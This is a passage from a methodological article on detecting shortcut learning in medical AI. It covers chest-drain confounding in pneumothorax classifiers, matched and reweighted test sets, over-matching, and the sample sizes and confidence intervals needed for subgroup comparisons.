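The reported figure is 0.87, which would require only about 59% of the positives to have drains. The sensitivities imply a similar share, about 64%. At the threshold where the model correctly classified half of the negatives, sensitivity was 0.94 overall, 0.99 with drains and 0.85 without.

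A later count suggests that the 80% figure is wrong. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,665 collapsed lungs in the official NIH test set, 1,692 (63%) of them with drains. With that share, the formula gives 0.88, which matches 0.87 to within rounding. This explanation is incomplete, because the two teams may not have used exactly the same test images and the conference paper does not state which negatives it used for each subgroup.

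The 80% probably comes from the earlier check of the labels, which reports the same number and relabelled only 50 images per disease. The paper on the model also repeats that check's figures of 90% and 60% as the positive predictive values (the share of cases called positive that really are positive) with and without drains. In the check, the 90% referred to all the images labelled as pneumothorax and the 60% to those without drains. Both measured the accuracy of the dataset's labels, not of any model's predictions.

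### Other explanations for the drain gap

If the 60% is roughly right, wrong labels could account for much of the low score on X-rays without drains. If ten drain-free X-rays were labelled positive but only six showed a collapsed lung, a perfect detector would rank those six above every healthy lung. It would do no better than chance on the other four, since they are healthy too. Its AUC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, not far above the real model's 0.77. The 60% may itself rest on about ten images, so this calculation is tentative.

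Untreated cases may also be harder to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists often miss small untreated collapsed lungs, and that this may exaggerate the gap between treated and untreated cases.

A model that detected only signs of lung collapse should have performed poorly on treated patients whose lungs had re-expanded, but this model's AUC for patients treated with drains was 0.94.

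*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) controls better for difficulty because it compared only small collapsed lungs, with and without a chest tube. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of several large medical models. Most of these classifiers did well when a tube was present, but none did better than random guessing when it was absent.

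The models also outlined the collapsed area, and did so poorly in both subgroups. Even after further training, the best conventional model scored only 0.248 in patients with a tube and 0.308 in those without, where 1 is a perfect match. If anything, the collapsed area was slightly easier to outline in patients without tubes, so difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain why classification succeeded in one subgroup and failed in the other. Further training also improved classification, so the reliance on tubes may not be permanent.

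### Later tests with and without drains

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, designed a replication that avoids the uncertainty about the negatives. They trained networks on CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, and built three test sets, each with 300 X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 300 negatives. All the patients with collapsed lungs had drains in one set, none did in another, and half did in the third. None of the negatives had a drain.

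The AUC was 0.85 with drains, 0.77 without and 0.81 for the mixture, which is halfway between the other two, as the formula predicts. The same networks had a larger gap on NIH images. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved every score but narrowed the CheXpert gap only from about 0.10 to 0.08. The test sets contained no healthy lungs with drains, so the experiment could not show whether a drain alone would cause a false positive.

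*Beyond Distribution Shift* reports that its 2023 experiment closely reproduced the original NIH result. The drain labels in that experiment came from a second network trained to recognise drains in a different collection.

The gap persists in newer models. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on images with drains than on images without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that combines precision with sensitivity and adjusts for how common the disease is. (In the abstract, they report that all six did better.) The exception, CXR-CLIP, had little performance to lose, because it had done no better than guessing on collapsed lungs in another dataset.

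Pedersen and colleagues took one of those six models, MedCLIP, and trained simple classifiers on its internal representations. They found a much smaller gap:

| Test | Test images | AUC with drains | AUC without drains | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 | Not stated |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 | No drains |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 | No drains |
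| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH | 0.84 | 0.81 | Apparently split by drain |

The last column may explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues seem to have compared positives with drains to negatives with drains, and positives without drains to negatives without. Within-group AUCs like these could be similar whether or not the model relied on drains.

Their drain labels for the negatives were also unreliable. A detector assigned them automatically and found drains in 46% of the healthy lungs, which seems far too many. When the researchers checked five images themselves, three that the detector had marked as drain-free contained a drain.

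### Ink on skin lesions

Patients with drains also differ from patients without them in other ways, which weakens all these comparisons. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the suspected proxy to an image and checking whether the model's answer changes. For example, doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it, so ink in a photograph could act as a proxy for melanoma. According to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, adding skin markings to images of moles can make a network flip its output.

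The mole is the same in both versions of the image, so neither difficulty nor wrong labels can explain the change in the model's answer. Someone still has to suspect the ink before running the test, and editing a drain into an X-ray convincingly is harder than drawing on a picture of skin. The test also differs slightly from a subgroup comparison because it measures whether ink can change the model's answer, while the harm in practice also depends on how often ink appears on harmless moles.

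### A commercial system without a gap

Not every model does worse on patients without drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial system designed to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, with access to each patient's other scans and reports. The researchers then measured how well the system detected simple collapsed lungs and tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the organs in the chest to one side. They measured each in four subgroups, making eight comparisons: patients without a drain, without fractures, without air under the skin, and not standing upright.

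They called the system non-inferior in a subgroup if the 95% interval for the difference in AUC between that subgroup and the whole test set, adjusted for the eight comparisons, stayed above −0.05. The system met this criterion in all eight comparisons. For simple collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in the subgroup without drains. The lowest AUC was 0.968, for patients who were not upright.

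The company, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two, declared no competing interests.

A margin of 0.05 is generous for a system this accurate. An AUC of 0.981 means that the system wrongly ranks about 2% of pairs of positive and negative cases, and a fall to 0.931 would more than triple that. But the result for patients without drains would hold with a much smaller margin, since the interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.011. A bigger concern is that this subgroup had only 65 simple collapsed lungs. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images, which the researchers list as a limitation.

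An AUC of 0.986 without drains is good evidence that the system can find collapsed lungs in untreated patients, which matters most for safety. It does not show that the system ignores drains, because the researchers removed patients with drains from both the positives and the negatives and did not report a separate result for them. The study's counts imply that about 170 patients had a drain but no collapsed lung. These would have been the ideal cases for checking whether a drain alone raises the score.

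Seah and colleagues think the system did well because its training labels treated drains and collapsed lungs as separate findings. They note that performance fell most in the subgroup defined by whether the patient was upright, the only one of the four that the training labels did not cover. They call this evidence circumstantial, and the drop could also be because collapsed lungs are harder to see when a patient is lying down.

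An earlier paper, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), offers some support. It describes a model that classifies both chest tubes and collapsed lungs, and reports comparable performance with and without tubes. The model also locates the lungs first and then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse, so the separate tube labels may not fully explain the result. Neither team reports training the same model without tube labels, which would be the obvious way to test how much they contribute.

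### Which variables are worth splitting by

The kinds of variable differ both in what they have exposed and in how easy they are to obtain:

| Kind of variable | Example | What splits have exposed | Usually recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Age, sex, race | Unequal performance, sometimes from a shortcut | Often |
| Disease subtype | Subtle hip fracture | Rare or difficult cases and poor labels | Rarely |
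| Treatment | Chest drain | Probable shortcuts in several models | Rarely |
| Imaging device | Scanner model | Differences that may come from a shortcut | Sometimes |
| Artefact | Ink, printed text | Shortcuts, mostly through edited images or inspection of the model | Almost never |

Demographic variables are the most convenient, but they can be missing or wrong. Seah and colleagues had no age or sex for the 43% of their cases that came from one public collection, and Pedersen and colleagues found incorrect ages in the NIH data. A model can also perform evenly across demographic groups while relying on something else. Most of the models that Sourget and colleagues tested did clearly worse in cases without drains, but their results were fairly even by sex and race, though not by age.

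Treatments are probably the best place to start a list of subgroups, because most of them, like the drain, follow the diagnosis and are missing from patients who still need to be diagnosed. Marks that doctors make once they suspect a disease, such as ink around a mole, belong on the list for the same reason. Disease subtypes belong there for a different reason, which is that a model that misses subtle fractures is dangerous even if it doesn't rely on a proxy.

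Neither CheXpert nor the NIH collection came with drain labels, and researchers are still adding their own. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which also studied the drain shortcut, had to train a drain detector first. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used a detector, and discarded every image on which the detector was uncertain. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but may remove the images where drains are hardest to see.

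It took a radiologist to notice that the drains mattered, but people without medical training can label them by hand for a subgroup analysis. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two non-experts study guidelines and then label 3,709 NIH images. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. A detector trained on their labels had an AUC of about 0.90 when tested against a radiologist's labels.

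## Balancing the test set on suspected confounders

The splits described so far mostly used one variable at a time, such as the hospital or the presence of a drain. But a model can combine many weak proxies, so each split may show little or no gap. Splitting by every variable at once is impractical, since 19 yes-or-no variables define 524,288 groups. Testers can instead rebalance the test set so that the suspected variables no longer predict the label, and then test the model again.

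### Matching positives with similar negatives

For each positive case, the tester picks a negative case with similar values on all the suspected confounders, and discards the leftover negatives. If the matching works, every age group and every scanner is equally common among positives and negatives. A model that detects only those confounders should then have an AUC of about 0.5, while a model that detects the disease should keep most of its performance.

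In the invented test set of 1,000 X-rays, only 25 positives had no chest drain and only 25 negatives had one. Exact matching keeps those 50, plus 25 positives with a drain and 25 negatives without one. On those 100 X-rays, the drain detector's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

A model that combines a proxy with real skill gets an intermediate AUC on the matched set. The earlier model with a large bonus for drains had an AUC of 0.8 within each half and 0.98 overall. In the matched set, the bonus makes the model right on the quarter of pairs where only the positive has a drain and wrong on the quarter where only the negative has one. On the remaining pairs, where both or neither have a drain, it is right 80% of the time, so its AUC is 0.65. Matching reveals a reliance on drains that the AUCs within each half don't show, but 0.65 understates how well the model could do if it ignored drains.

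With only a few variables, testers can require an exact match. With more, they usually match each positive patient to the nearest negative one by some measure of distance, or match on the propensity score, which is a patient's estimated chance of being positive given the variables. They can also combine these methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, matched patients to healthy people by age and sex separately for each scanner model, so that a classifier could not infer the diagnosis from the scanner.

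### Reweighting instead of discarding

Reweighting keeps every case but makes some count for more than others. To make the negatives resemble the positives, each negative with confounder values *v* gets the weight

w(v) = P(positive | v) / P(negative | v)

and the AUC becomes a weighted share of correctly ranked pairs, in which each pair counts according to the weight of its negative case. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give this formula for making one subgroup resemble another, and here the label takes the place of the subgroup. The probabilities usually come from a second model that predicts the label from the confounders alone.

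In the drain example, 95% of the X-rays with a drain are positive, so each of the 25 negatives with a drain gets a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each of the 475 without a drain gets 1/19. The weighted negatives have drains as often as the positives do, and the drain detector's AUC is again 0.5.

Weighting keeps all the cases, but most of the negatives now contribute little. The 25 negatives with drains carry 95% of the weight, so the effective sample size of the 500 negatives, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 28. Pfohl and colleagues warn that small denominators produce extreme weights and unstable estimates. They describe an alternative by Cai and colleagues that reweights both groups towards the region where they overlap. In the drain example, this would make drains equally common among positives and negatives, as matching does, but with an effective sample size of 95 in each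 group instead of 50.

### Recorded variables and overlapping groups

Both methods can balance only recorded variables. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, whose hip-fracture study is described below, note that the largest public radiology datasets contain no details of how the hospital acquired the images. Even in their own data, they had to estimate missing values such as body mass index, and matching on estimates may leave some of the real difference between groups.

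Balancing also requires both positives and negatives in each group. If every patient from one clinic has the disease, there is no healthy patient from that clinic to match or to give more weight. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) had this problem with the voice recordings in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*. All 62 Canadian participants in the Parkinson's analysis had the disease, so the researchers had to leave Canada out.

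A COVID-19 study came close to having no overlap. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, planned the testing of models that listen for the infection in voices and coughs. The volunteers came either from England's testing service, which mostly saw people with symptoms, or from a random survey of the population:

| Recruited through | Tested positive | Tested negative |
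|---|---|---|
| Testing service | 13,035 | 962 |
| Random survey | 164 | 22,857 |

Guessing the result from the recruitment route would have been right 97% of the time. Matching was possible only because the team had deliberately put the rare combinations of route and result into the test set.

### The hip-fracture study

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) is an early and unusually thorough demonstration of matching. The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016, of which 3% showed a fracture. Their simple model used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into a list of features, then predicted fracture with a regression on ten summaries of those features. The model's AUC was 0.78 on 5,970 held-out X-rays.

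The researchers also had five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 variables about the hospital's process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. They could predict all 19 from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner and 0.79 for order priority, which was slightly higher than the AUC for fracture. Most of the variables were also associated with fracture, and the hospital-process variables alone, without any image, predicted it with an AUC of 0.89. The fracture model could therefore have used many of these variables as proxies.

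To find out whether the model used the suspected confounders, the researchers built several smaller test sets. Each had the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without a fracture (controls), chosen differently for each set. For the matched sets, they calculated how much each fracture case differed from each possible control across the chosen variables, then repeatedly took the closest unused control.

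| How they chose the negatives | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The 95% interval for the last result was 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. Random selection barely changed the AUC, so the smaller test set did not cause the fall.

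This model would have passed a test matched only on age and sex, which most developers could run and which was demanding here. The average ages in each test set imply that matching made the patients without fractures about 16 years older, yet the AUC was only 0.01 lower than with random selection. The problem appeared only when the researchers also matched on symptoms and on what the hospital did. Matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the two most common scanners, so the fall to 0.67 may partly reflect the scanner rather than the symptoms.

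Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the model was predicting fracture indirectly, through the associated variables. This conclusion calls for some caution, for two reasons. Matched controls may be harder to classify, since an elderly patient who has just fallen may have a hip that looks worse than the average hip in the archive. Also, the 0.52 doesn't prove that the scores contained no information about fractures, because the influence of the scanner and other variables could have hidden a small ability to detect them, as in the drain example. Comparing each fracture only with its own matched control would be a more sensitive test for that ability.

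A model's performance can also drop on a rebuilt test set because of the rebuilding itself. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to test images equally often in every class, so that the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Even the baseline network trained on clean images did significantly worse on these images, perhaps because the additions had damaged useful texture. Matching avoids this particular problem because it doesn't alter the images.

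### A hip-fracture model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which missed about 9% of cervical fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 with randomly chosen negatives and stayed at 0.99 after full matching (95% interval 0.98 to 1.0). Matching does not automatically cause a large fall in AUC, so the test can show either that a model relies on the suspected confounders or that it does not.

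The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass. But an unmatched confounder could explain an AUC of 0.99 only if it separated fractures from healthy hips almost perfectly, which few hospital variables are likely to do.

The two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to show why one passed. The Adelaide dataset had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, partly hand-checked labels and patients from emergency departments only. The Adelaide system also found the hip joint and then analyzed it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while the Mount Sinai model received the whole X-ray shrunk to 299 × 299. That much shrinking may erase a thin fracture line but probably preserves the general look of a scanner's images.

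Other models lose only part of their performance on a balanced test set. Shukla and colleagues trained a network to recognise Parkinson's disease from speech, and it reached an AUC of 0.843 on all 253 participants. A regression using only age and sex reached 0.875. In 28 pairs of Americans aged 60 to 80, matched on age and sex, the network still scored 0.760, significantly better than age alone. The researchers consider their least confounded estimate to be 0.726, the network's AUC on all the Americans in that age range. Some of the signal does seem to come from the disease, though much less than a reader would infer from the AUC of 0.843.

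A urine test for cancer held up even more clearly after age matching. In *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Urine Volatomic Assay for Multi‐Cancer Detection* (2026), the people with cancer had a median age of 59 and the controls 40. Among 222 people matched to within three years of age, the test had an AUC of 0.994, while the AUC for age alone fell to 0.519. This rules out age as the main explanation, but the Mount Sinai model also did well after demographic matching. The paper warns that differences between the participating sites could still play a part. The AUC was 0.983 at the one site that contributed both patients and controls, which makes site differences a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out differences in how staff there recruited the two groups.

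### What matching costs

Matching on all the variables reduced the Mount Sinai test set from 5,970 images to 411. Precision fell less than this suggests, because the researchers kept all 207 fractures and discarded only negatives, which they had far more of than they needed. The width of the 95% confidence interval for the AUC grew from 0.07 to 0.12. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the 411 images came from only 186 patients and the calculation treated every image as independent.

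The loss is more serious when matching also removes positives, as in the drain example, where 450 of the 500 positives had no counterpart. Pigoli and colleagues' test set shrank from 11,121 people to 1,968. Small studies may have almost no data left. *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (2026), which diagnosed neurological diseases from the way people walk, began with 63 people. Strict age matching left 28, and the interval for the AUC ran from 0.651 to 0.915. The study uses this result to check the direction of the effect, not to measure its size.

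Matching can also be incomplete. A simple check is to train a model on the recorded variables alone and test it on the matched set, where it should do no better than guessing. When Pigoli and colleagues did this, the model had an AUC of 0.95 on a random test set and 0.59 on the matched one. It probably still beat guessing because they had matched on age in ten-year bands and on some symptoms, such as cough, but not on others, such as loss of taste. A model that used only the audio scored 0.60 on the same matched set, so the leftover imbalance could account for nearly all of its apparent skill.

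### Over-matching

Balancing on the wrong variable can remove the signal a model should detect. If a model uses the sound of coughing to detect a disease that causes it, comparing only people who cough equally often removes much of the legitimate signal. Epidemiologists call this over-matching. Although a fracture can cause pain, matching on pain is unlikely to have had this effect in the hip study, because the broken bone is still visible when the matched control is also in pain. The danger is greatest when the disease affects the model's input mainly through the matched variable.

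The COVID-19 project is a good test of the objection because it deliberately matched on symptoms. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) report the main results, based on recordings of 67,842 people, in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. Their best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set, but only 0.619 after exact matching on recruitment route, age, gender and symptoms. The AUC was about equally low within the separate matched groups, so differences between the groups were not masking strong performance within them. Matching the training data as well raised the AUC on the matched test set only to 0.635.

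Coppock and colleagues defend the matching with a causal diagram and a precise statement of what they wanted the model to detect. People can report a cough on a questionnaire, so an audio test is useful only if it detects something they can't report. Symptoms had also influenced who joined the study. The correlation between symptoms and COVID-19 was 0.66 among the participants, but would have been about 0.15 in a random sample of the population. Matching therefore removed an association that was partly an artefact of recruitment and partly a real effect of the disease.

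This defence works if the question is what audio adds to a questionnaire, but not if it is how well audio detects COVID-19 when nobody has asked about symptoms. For a more practical estimate, the researchers built another test set with realistic proportions, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. There the audio model had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.757 for a model that used symptoms and demographic details. Combining them gave 0.787. The same audio model has an AUC of 0.846, 0.733 or 0.619, depending on how strongly symptoms and infection are associated in the test set.

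The decision to balance the test set on a variable should depend on whether the variable will be available, and equally informative, where people use the model, which can't be determined from the data. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the control variables from knowledge of the field and its causal relationships. A simple rule against matching on consequences of the disease would be wrong, because it would also rule out balancing chest drains, which untreated patients lack.

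### Tumour biomarkers

The same issue arises with models that predict biomarkers, such as mutations that affect the choice of treatment, from microscope slides of tumours. The University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, so a model can predict the mutation by recognising MSI. When the researchers tested models only on MSI-positive tumours, or only on high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially, though the release does not include the size of the drop.

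It compares the models with a simple baseline, tumour grade, which pathologists already assess. For certain biomarkers the models reached just over 80% accuracy, while grade alone gave about 75%. Whether stratifying by MSI is over-matching depends on what the doctor already knows. If the laboratory has tested for MSI, a model that only detects MSI adds nothing. If it hasn't, the model's predictions may still help for patients in whom MSI and the biomarker go together as they did in training, but they will mislead for the others.

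All these tests require someone to name the confounder. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* by changing the mix of patients without knowing which variable matters. For example, they form one group from the 10% of patients with the highest scores and check whether the link between the model's representation and the outcome changes more than chance would explain. In data from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer, the method detected confounding by cancer type that the AUC had not revealed.

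The method is less reliable than matching on a known variable. In simulations with fairly strong confounding, it identified 58% to 83% of confounded cases for some kinds of model, but only 23% to 45% for others. For the real patients, Steiner and colleagues confirmed the method's findings by stratifying on the confounder afterwards.

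## How many cases a subgroup comparison needs

Splitting or matching a test set leaves smaller groups, and chance affects the results of small groups more. A model with a true detection rate of 90% for collapsed lungs will still miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time. Before testers interpret a difference between groups, they need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

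### The uncertainty in one subgroup

If a model has sensitivity *p* and the subgroup contains *n* positive cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Take a sensitivity measured on 38 positives, the number of subtle hip fractures in the Adelaide study. If the model finds 34 of them, the sensitivity is 0.895, the standard error is 0.050, and the Wald interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups, runs from 0.76 to 0.96. Its formula is

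(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

and it works roughly as if the tester had added two successes and two failures to the data. The model might therefore miss anywhere from 4% to 24% of such fractures.

Because *n* counts only the positives, a large subgroup can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. For 711 images of morbidly obese patients, they could measure accuracy to within 0.03 but sensitivity only to within 0.08.

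*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review, works through an example with an expected sensitivity of 0.90 and a desired margin of error of 0.05. This takes about 138 positive cases, or 692 patients in total if 20% have the disease. If only 3% have it, as in Mount Sinai's hip X-rays, it takes about 4,600 patients. Halving the margin of error nearly quadruples the number of positive cases needed, from 145 at 0.05 to 562 at 0.025 in a table from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026).

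### Where the standard intervals fail

The Wald interval is unreliable when a group is small and the model does well. If a model finds all ten positives in a subgroup, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 1 to 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.95 will find all ten about 60% of the time, and the Wald interval then excludes that value. The 95% Wald interval therefore contains the true sensitivity only about 40% of the time.

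In Anglin's simulations of high proportions with fewer than 50 cases, Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval and two other alternatives stayed close to 95% or above. The basic bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases, also did poorly, because if all ten cases are successes, every resample is all successes too. Wald intervals for the difference between two groups are also unreliable. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) calculates their exact coverage and finds it erratic. The intervals were too narrow on the whole, but too wide with 20 cases per group and a true rate of 5% in both.

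Measures based on the AUC have similar problems. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) looked for subgroups of intensive-care patients in which two models differed in AUC. In simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no true difference, the procedure flagged a difference 60.6% of the time, while the large-sample formula had predicted 29.2%. The two rates were closer with about 200 patients or more. Small samples had less effect on Wald intervals for the study's own index, which combines the AUC difference with mortality. These intervals covered the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and about 95% with 100 or more.

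All these formulas also assume independent cases, which several X-rays of one patient are not. Anglin gives a standard correction, the design effect:

1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here *B* is the average number of cases per person, and ρ measures how similar the model's performance is on cases from the same person. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. If ρ were 0.1, those snippets would provide only as much information as about 860 independent ones. When the researchers treated every snippet as independent, speech recognition systems seemed to have errors specific to particular combinations of race and gender (*p* < 0.001). When they averaged each speaker's results first,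 the evidence for these combination-specific errors disappeared, although the separate differences by race and by gender remained.

### The number of cases needed to detect a gap

Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one, because both measurements are uncertain. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation for the number of positives needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

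The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where no gap exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200.

| True sensitivities | Positives per group | Images per group at 3% prevalence | Positives in the worse group if the other has ten times as many |
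|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 197 | about 6,600 | 133 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 683 | about 22,800 | 429 |

The last column is closer to most real subgroup analyses, which compare a small group with a large remainder. A large remainder helps, but even with an unlimited number of other patients, the tester would still need about 126 positives in the subgroup to detect the larger gap. With 38 positives in each of two groups, the power to detect that gap is only about 23%.

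Small groups can still give clear results when the model is nearly perfect elsewhere. If a model finds 98% of positives, it will miss two out of two by chance only once in 2,500. But Bissoto and colleagues' model found only 47% of enlarged hearts, so a subgroup with four enlarged hearts could not give a significant result at the 5% level. Even if the model missed all four, chance would produce that result about 8% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the general point that a few cases may never be conclusive, however large the gap.

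### Comparing a subgroup with the remaining cases

Comparing a subgroup with the overall score understates how much it differs from the remaining cases, because the overall score includes the subgroup. If the subgroup contains a share *w* of the positives, its gap from the overall sensitivity is (1 − *w*) times its gap from the rest. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 in a subgroup with 40% of the positives and 0.90 in the rest. Overall sensitivity is then 0.86, so the gap appears to be 0.06 instead of 0.10. The usual test also assumes that the two groups share no cases, which is not true of this comparison.

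Bissoto and colleagues therefore compared each subgroup with its complement (all the remaining cases). They divided the difference between the two proportions by its standard error and checked whether the result was larger than chance would explain. For 15 subgroups, this method also needs only 15 tests, while comparing every pair needs 105. More tests produce more false alarms unless the tester corrects for them.

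When several properties define a subgroup, "complement" can also mean the cases that differ on all of them. For example, *meval*, a software toolbox for such analyses (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, leaving out older women and younger men. This gives a clear contrast if sex and age each affect performance separately. But if a model did badly on both young women and older men, and well on everyone else, this comparison would show no gap, while a comparison with all the remaining cases would.

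### Significant in one group but not in another

Another common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and then compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose a developer wants a sensitivity of at least 0.90, and the model detects 160 of 200 positive cases in one hospital and 16 of 20 in another. Sensitivity is 0.80 in both, but only the first result is significantly below 0.90, solely because the second hospital has fewer positive cases.

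Subgroups of equal size can also appear to differ when they don't. *p value variability and subgroup testing* considers an experiment with 80% power, split into equal male and female halves. Power in each half falls to about 50%, so even if the treatment works equally well in both sexes, there is a 50% chance that the result is significant in one sex but not the other.

This mistake is common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers looking for different treatment effects in males and females tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly compared whether the effect was statistically significant in each sex. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, tells authors to ask whether the effects in the subgroups differ significantly.

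The direct test has low power, which may be part of why people avoid it. The difference between two equal halves of a test set has about twice the standard error of the overall score, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many cases. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* notes that researchers sometimes accept a 10% significance level instead of 5% for this reason, and says they should agree on this in advance.

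### Why a non-significant gap does not clear a model

Suppose a model finds 34 of 40 collapsed lungs without a drain (85%) and 360 of 400 with a drain (90%). The gap is far from significant, but its 95% interval runs from 16 percentage points worse without a drain to 6 points better. The data are consistent with both a model that ignores drains and one that depends on them heavily. With ten times as many cases and the same percentages, the interval would run from 9 points worse to 1 point worse, and the gap would be significant.

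A non-inferiority test, which Seah and colleagues used on their commercial X-ray system, assumes that the subgroup does unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. The tester chooses a margin in advance, say 5 points, and concludes that the subgroup does acceptably well only if the whole interval lies above −5. The drain example fails this test with 40 drain-free cases.

Showing that a gap is small takes about as many cases as finding one. If the true sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 566 positives per group for 80% power, which means about 18,900 images per group at 3% prevalence. A 10-point margin needs about 142 positives per group. Developers should base the margin on how much extra harm would be acceptable, and not widen it because the test set is small.

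One can also require a minimum performance in every subgroup instead of a small gap between subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this test. The "optimist" version assumes that the model meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, so a subgroup passes if the upper end of its interval reaches the minimum. The "pessimist" version assumes that the model falls short, so the lower end must reach the minimum. Using the paper's formula, a model that finds 34 of 38 positives passes the optimist test for any minimum up to 0.98, but the pessimist test only up to 0.81. If it finds three of five, the limits are 0.96 and 0.24. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the optimist test can reward developers for not collecting more data, since a poor model may pass only because the data are sparse.

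A minimum is the better test of whether a model is safe for a group of patients, but comparing groups gives better evidence of whether it relies on a proxy. A model that relies on drains could still exceed a minimum of 0.70 both in patients with drains and in those without. Sensitivity alone isn't enough for either purpose. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on trials of diagnostic tests, requires sensitivity and specificity each to exceed its own minimum. The drain detector would fail that requirement among patients with drains, because its specificity there is zero.

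### The KAISEN audit

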